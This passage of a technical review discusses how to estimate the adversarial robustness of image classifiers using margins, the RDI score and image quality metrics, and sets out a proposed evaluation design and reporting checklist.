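Ngnawé and colleagues tested whether the margin alone can rank images by their distance from the boundary. They used FAB to measure the distance for 10,000 test images on each of 32 adversarially trained CIFAR networks. They compared the two rankings using the Kendall correlation, which is the share of image pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. A value of 0.75 means that about seven of every eight pairs were in the same order. The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the networks. For the other two, it was 0.28 and 0.43.

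Margins can also reduce the number of images that need to be attacked in testing. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked a random sample of images, found the margin that best separated vulnerable from robust ones, and applied that threshold to the whole test set. With 300 attacked images, the estimated accuracy under attack was usually within about 2 percentage points of the AutoAttack figure on CIFAR-10. The estimate was much less accurate for the two networks with low correlations.

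The margin threshold has to be set separately for each network. The threshold that caught 95% of the vulnerable images at 8/255 was 1.2 for one CIFAR-10 network and 11.0 for another. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes its margins ten times larger without changing any label. Dividing the margin by the gradient cancels this scaling, because the gradient grows by the same factor.

Other methods predict the robustness of a whole network. Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, use only unaltered images and the network's outputs. They group the outputs by predicted class, then compute two averages: how far each class centre lies from the overall centre (InterD), and how far a class's members lie from their own centre (IntraD). The score is

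RDI = (InterD − IntraD) / max(InterD, IntraD)

A high RDI means the classes are compact and well separated. Calculating it took 4.4 seconds on average, compared with 133 seconds for a PGD test. Within each of five image datasets, RDI ranked the six or seven networks in the same order as their average accuracy under four attacks.

That result is promising but narrow. Song and colleagues tested each dataset at only one budget, and RDI doesn't depend on the budget, so it cannot predict a curve of accuracy against budget or show where two such curves cross. The CIFAR-10 attack may also have been weak. Its budget was 0.1, but ten PGD steps of 0.0025 move a pixel by at most 0.025 from the starting point. RDI measures how far apart the outputs are, not how quickly they change as the image changes, so two networks with the same RDI can differ in robustness.

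*Auto-ART* (2026) compared RDI with AutoAttack on ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench and found a Kendall correlation of 0.82, which means the two ranked about 41 of the 45 pairs of networks in the same order. A score like RDI could help decide which networks to test first, but ten networks are too few to show how well it would work on an unusual defence.

Individual images can also be scored by how easy they are to attack. According to *OTI* (2026), earlier measures of this depend on a substitute network. One uses a detector trained on the smallest perturbations that fool the substitute, and another counts how many of the substitute's gradient entries are close to zero. *OTI* proposes a measure that needs no network. Such a measure could identify images that are easy to attack on most classifiers, but it gives an image the same score whether the classifier is robust or fragile.

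### A fair test of quality scores

Existing studies don't establish whether adding SSIM, ERGAS or SAM to simpler predictors improves the prediction. A fair test would start with images that the classifier labels correctly, so that every error comes from the perturbation. It would then use the classifier's accuracy curve to choose perturbation budgets, for example those that leave about 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the images correctly classified. For an ordinary network, all of these budgets may be smaller than one intensity level per pixel. If so, the images must not be rounded to whole pixel values before testing.

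The test needs several attacks, both fixed-budget and smallest-change, and several classifiers, including ordinary and adversarially trained ones. Every perturbed image should stay in the data, whether or not it fooled the classifier. Two controls would show whether a predictor depends on anything besides the size of the perturbation: random noise with the same L2 norm as each attack, and each attack's perturbation with its sign reversed.

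The researchers would then train a model to predict whether each image is misclassified, using different sets of inputs:

| Inputs | Question |
| --- | --- |
| None (always predict the average error rate) | How well can a guess do? |
| L2 | How much does the size of the change explain? |
| L2, SSIM, ERGAS and SAM | Do quality scores add anything to size? |
| L2 and margin | How much does one run of the classifier add? |
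| L2, margin and first-order distance | How much does the gradient add? |
| All of the above | Do quality scores still add anything with access to the classifier? |

PSNR is left out because it duplicates L2 for images of the same size. SSIM might improve the prediction, since it varies with texture even when the perturbation size is fixed. If heavily textured photographs are easier or harder to attack, SSIM could partly reflect the texture of the original photograph, so the researchers should also try that texture as an input.

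All versions of one photograph should be in either the training data or the test data, not both. Harder tests leave a whole attack or a whole classifier out of training. Prediction errors should be reported in percentage points, separately for each attack and classifier before any pooling. If the model predicts 60% accuracy for a new attack and the true figure is 45%, the error of 15 points is easier to interpret than a correlation coefficient. The sample must also be large enough, since at 50% accuracy the 95% margin of error is about 10 points with 100 images and 3 points with 1,000.

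### What to report

A useful report gives the accuracy on unaltered images and at every perturbation budget, the norm, the number of images, and the rule for excluding any. It also describes the attack well enough for others to repeat it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* summarises a 2019 checklist in which Carlini and colleagues recommend using varied attacks, adapting attacks to the particular defence, and checking that each attack ran long enough to converge.

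Quality scores should cover failed attacks as well as successful ones. Suppose an attack succeeds on 20% of images, with an average SSIM of 0.97, and fails on the rest, with an average of 0.93. Reporting only the successes gives 0.97, but the average over all attacked images is 0.938. The gap may also help show whether the attack succeeds on a particular kind of image. If an attack leaves some images unchanged, the report should state how many and how their infinite PSNR was handled.

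Each score also needs its software, version and settings:

- PSNR: the maximum pixel value and the treatment of colour.
- SSIM: the maximum pixel value, the window size and the handling of edges.
- ERGAS: the full formula, including the resolution ratio.
- SAM: whether the angle is per pixel or per band, and whether it is in degrees or radians.

The quality scores and the accuracy should come from the same saved images, after any clipping and rounding. Readers can then check that the PSNR is no lower than an L∞ budget allows. Publishing the classifier's margin and the distance to the decision boundary for each image, along with its quality scores, would let others test new predictors of accuracy loss without repeating the attacks.
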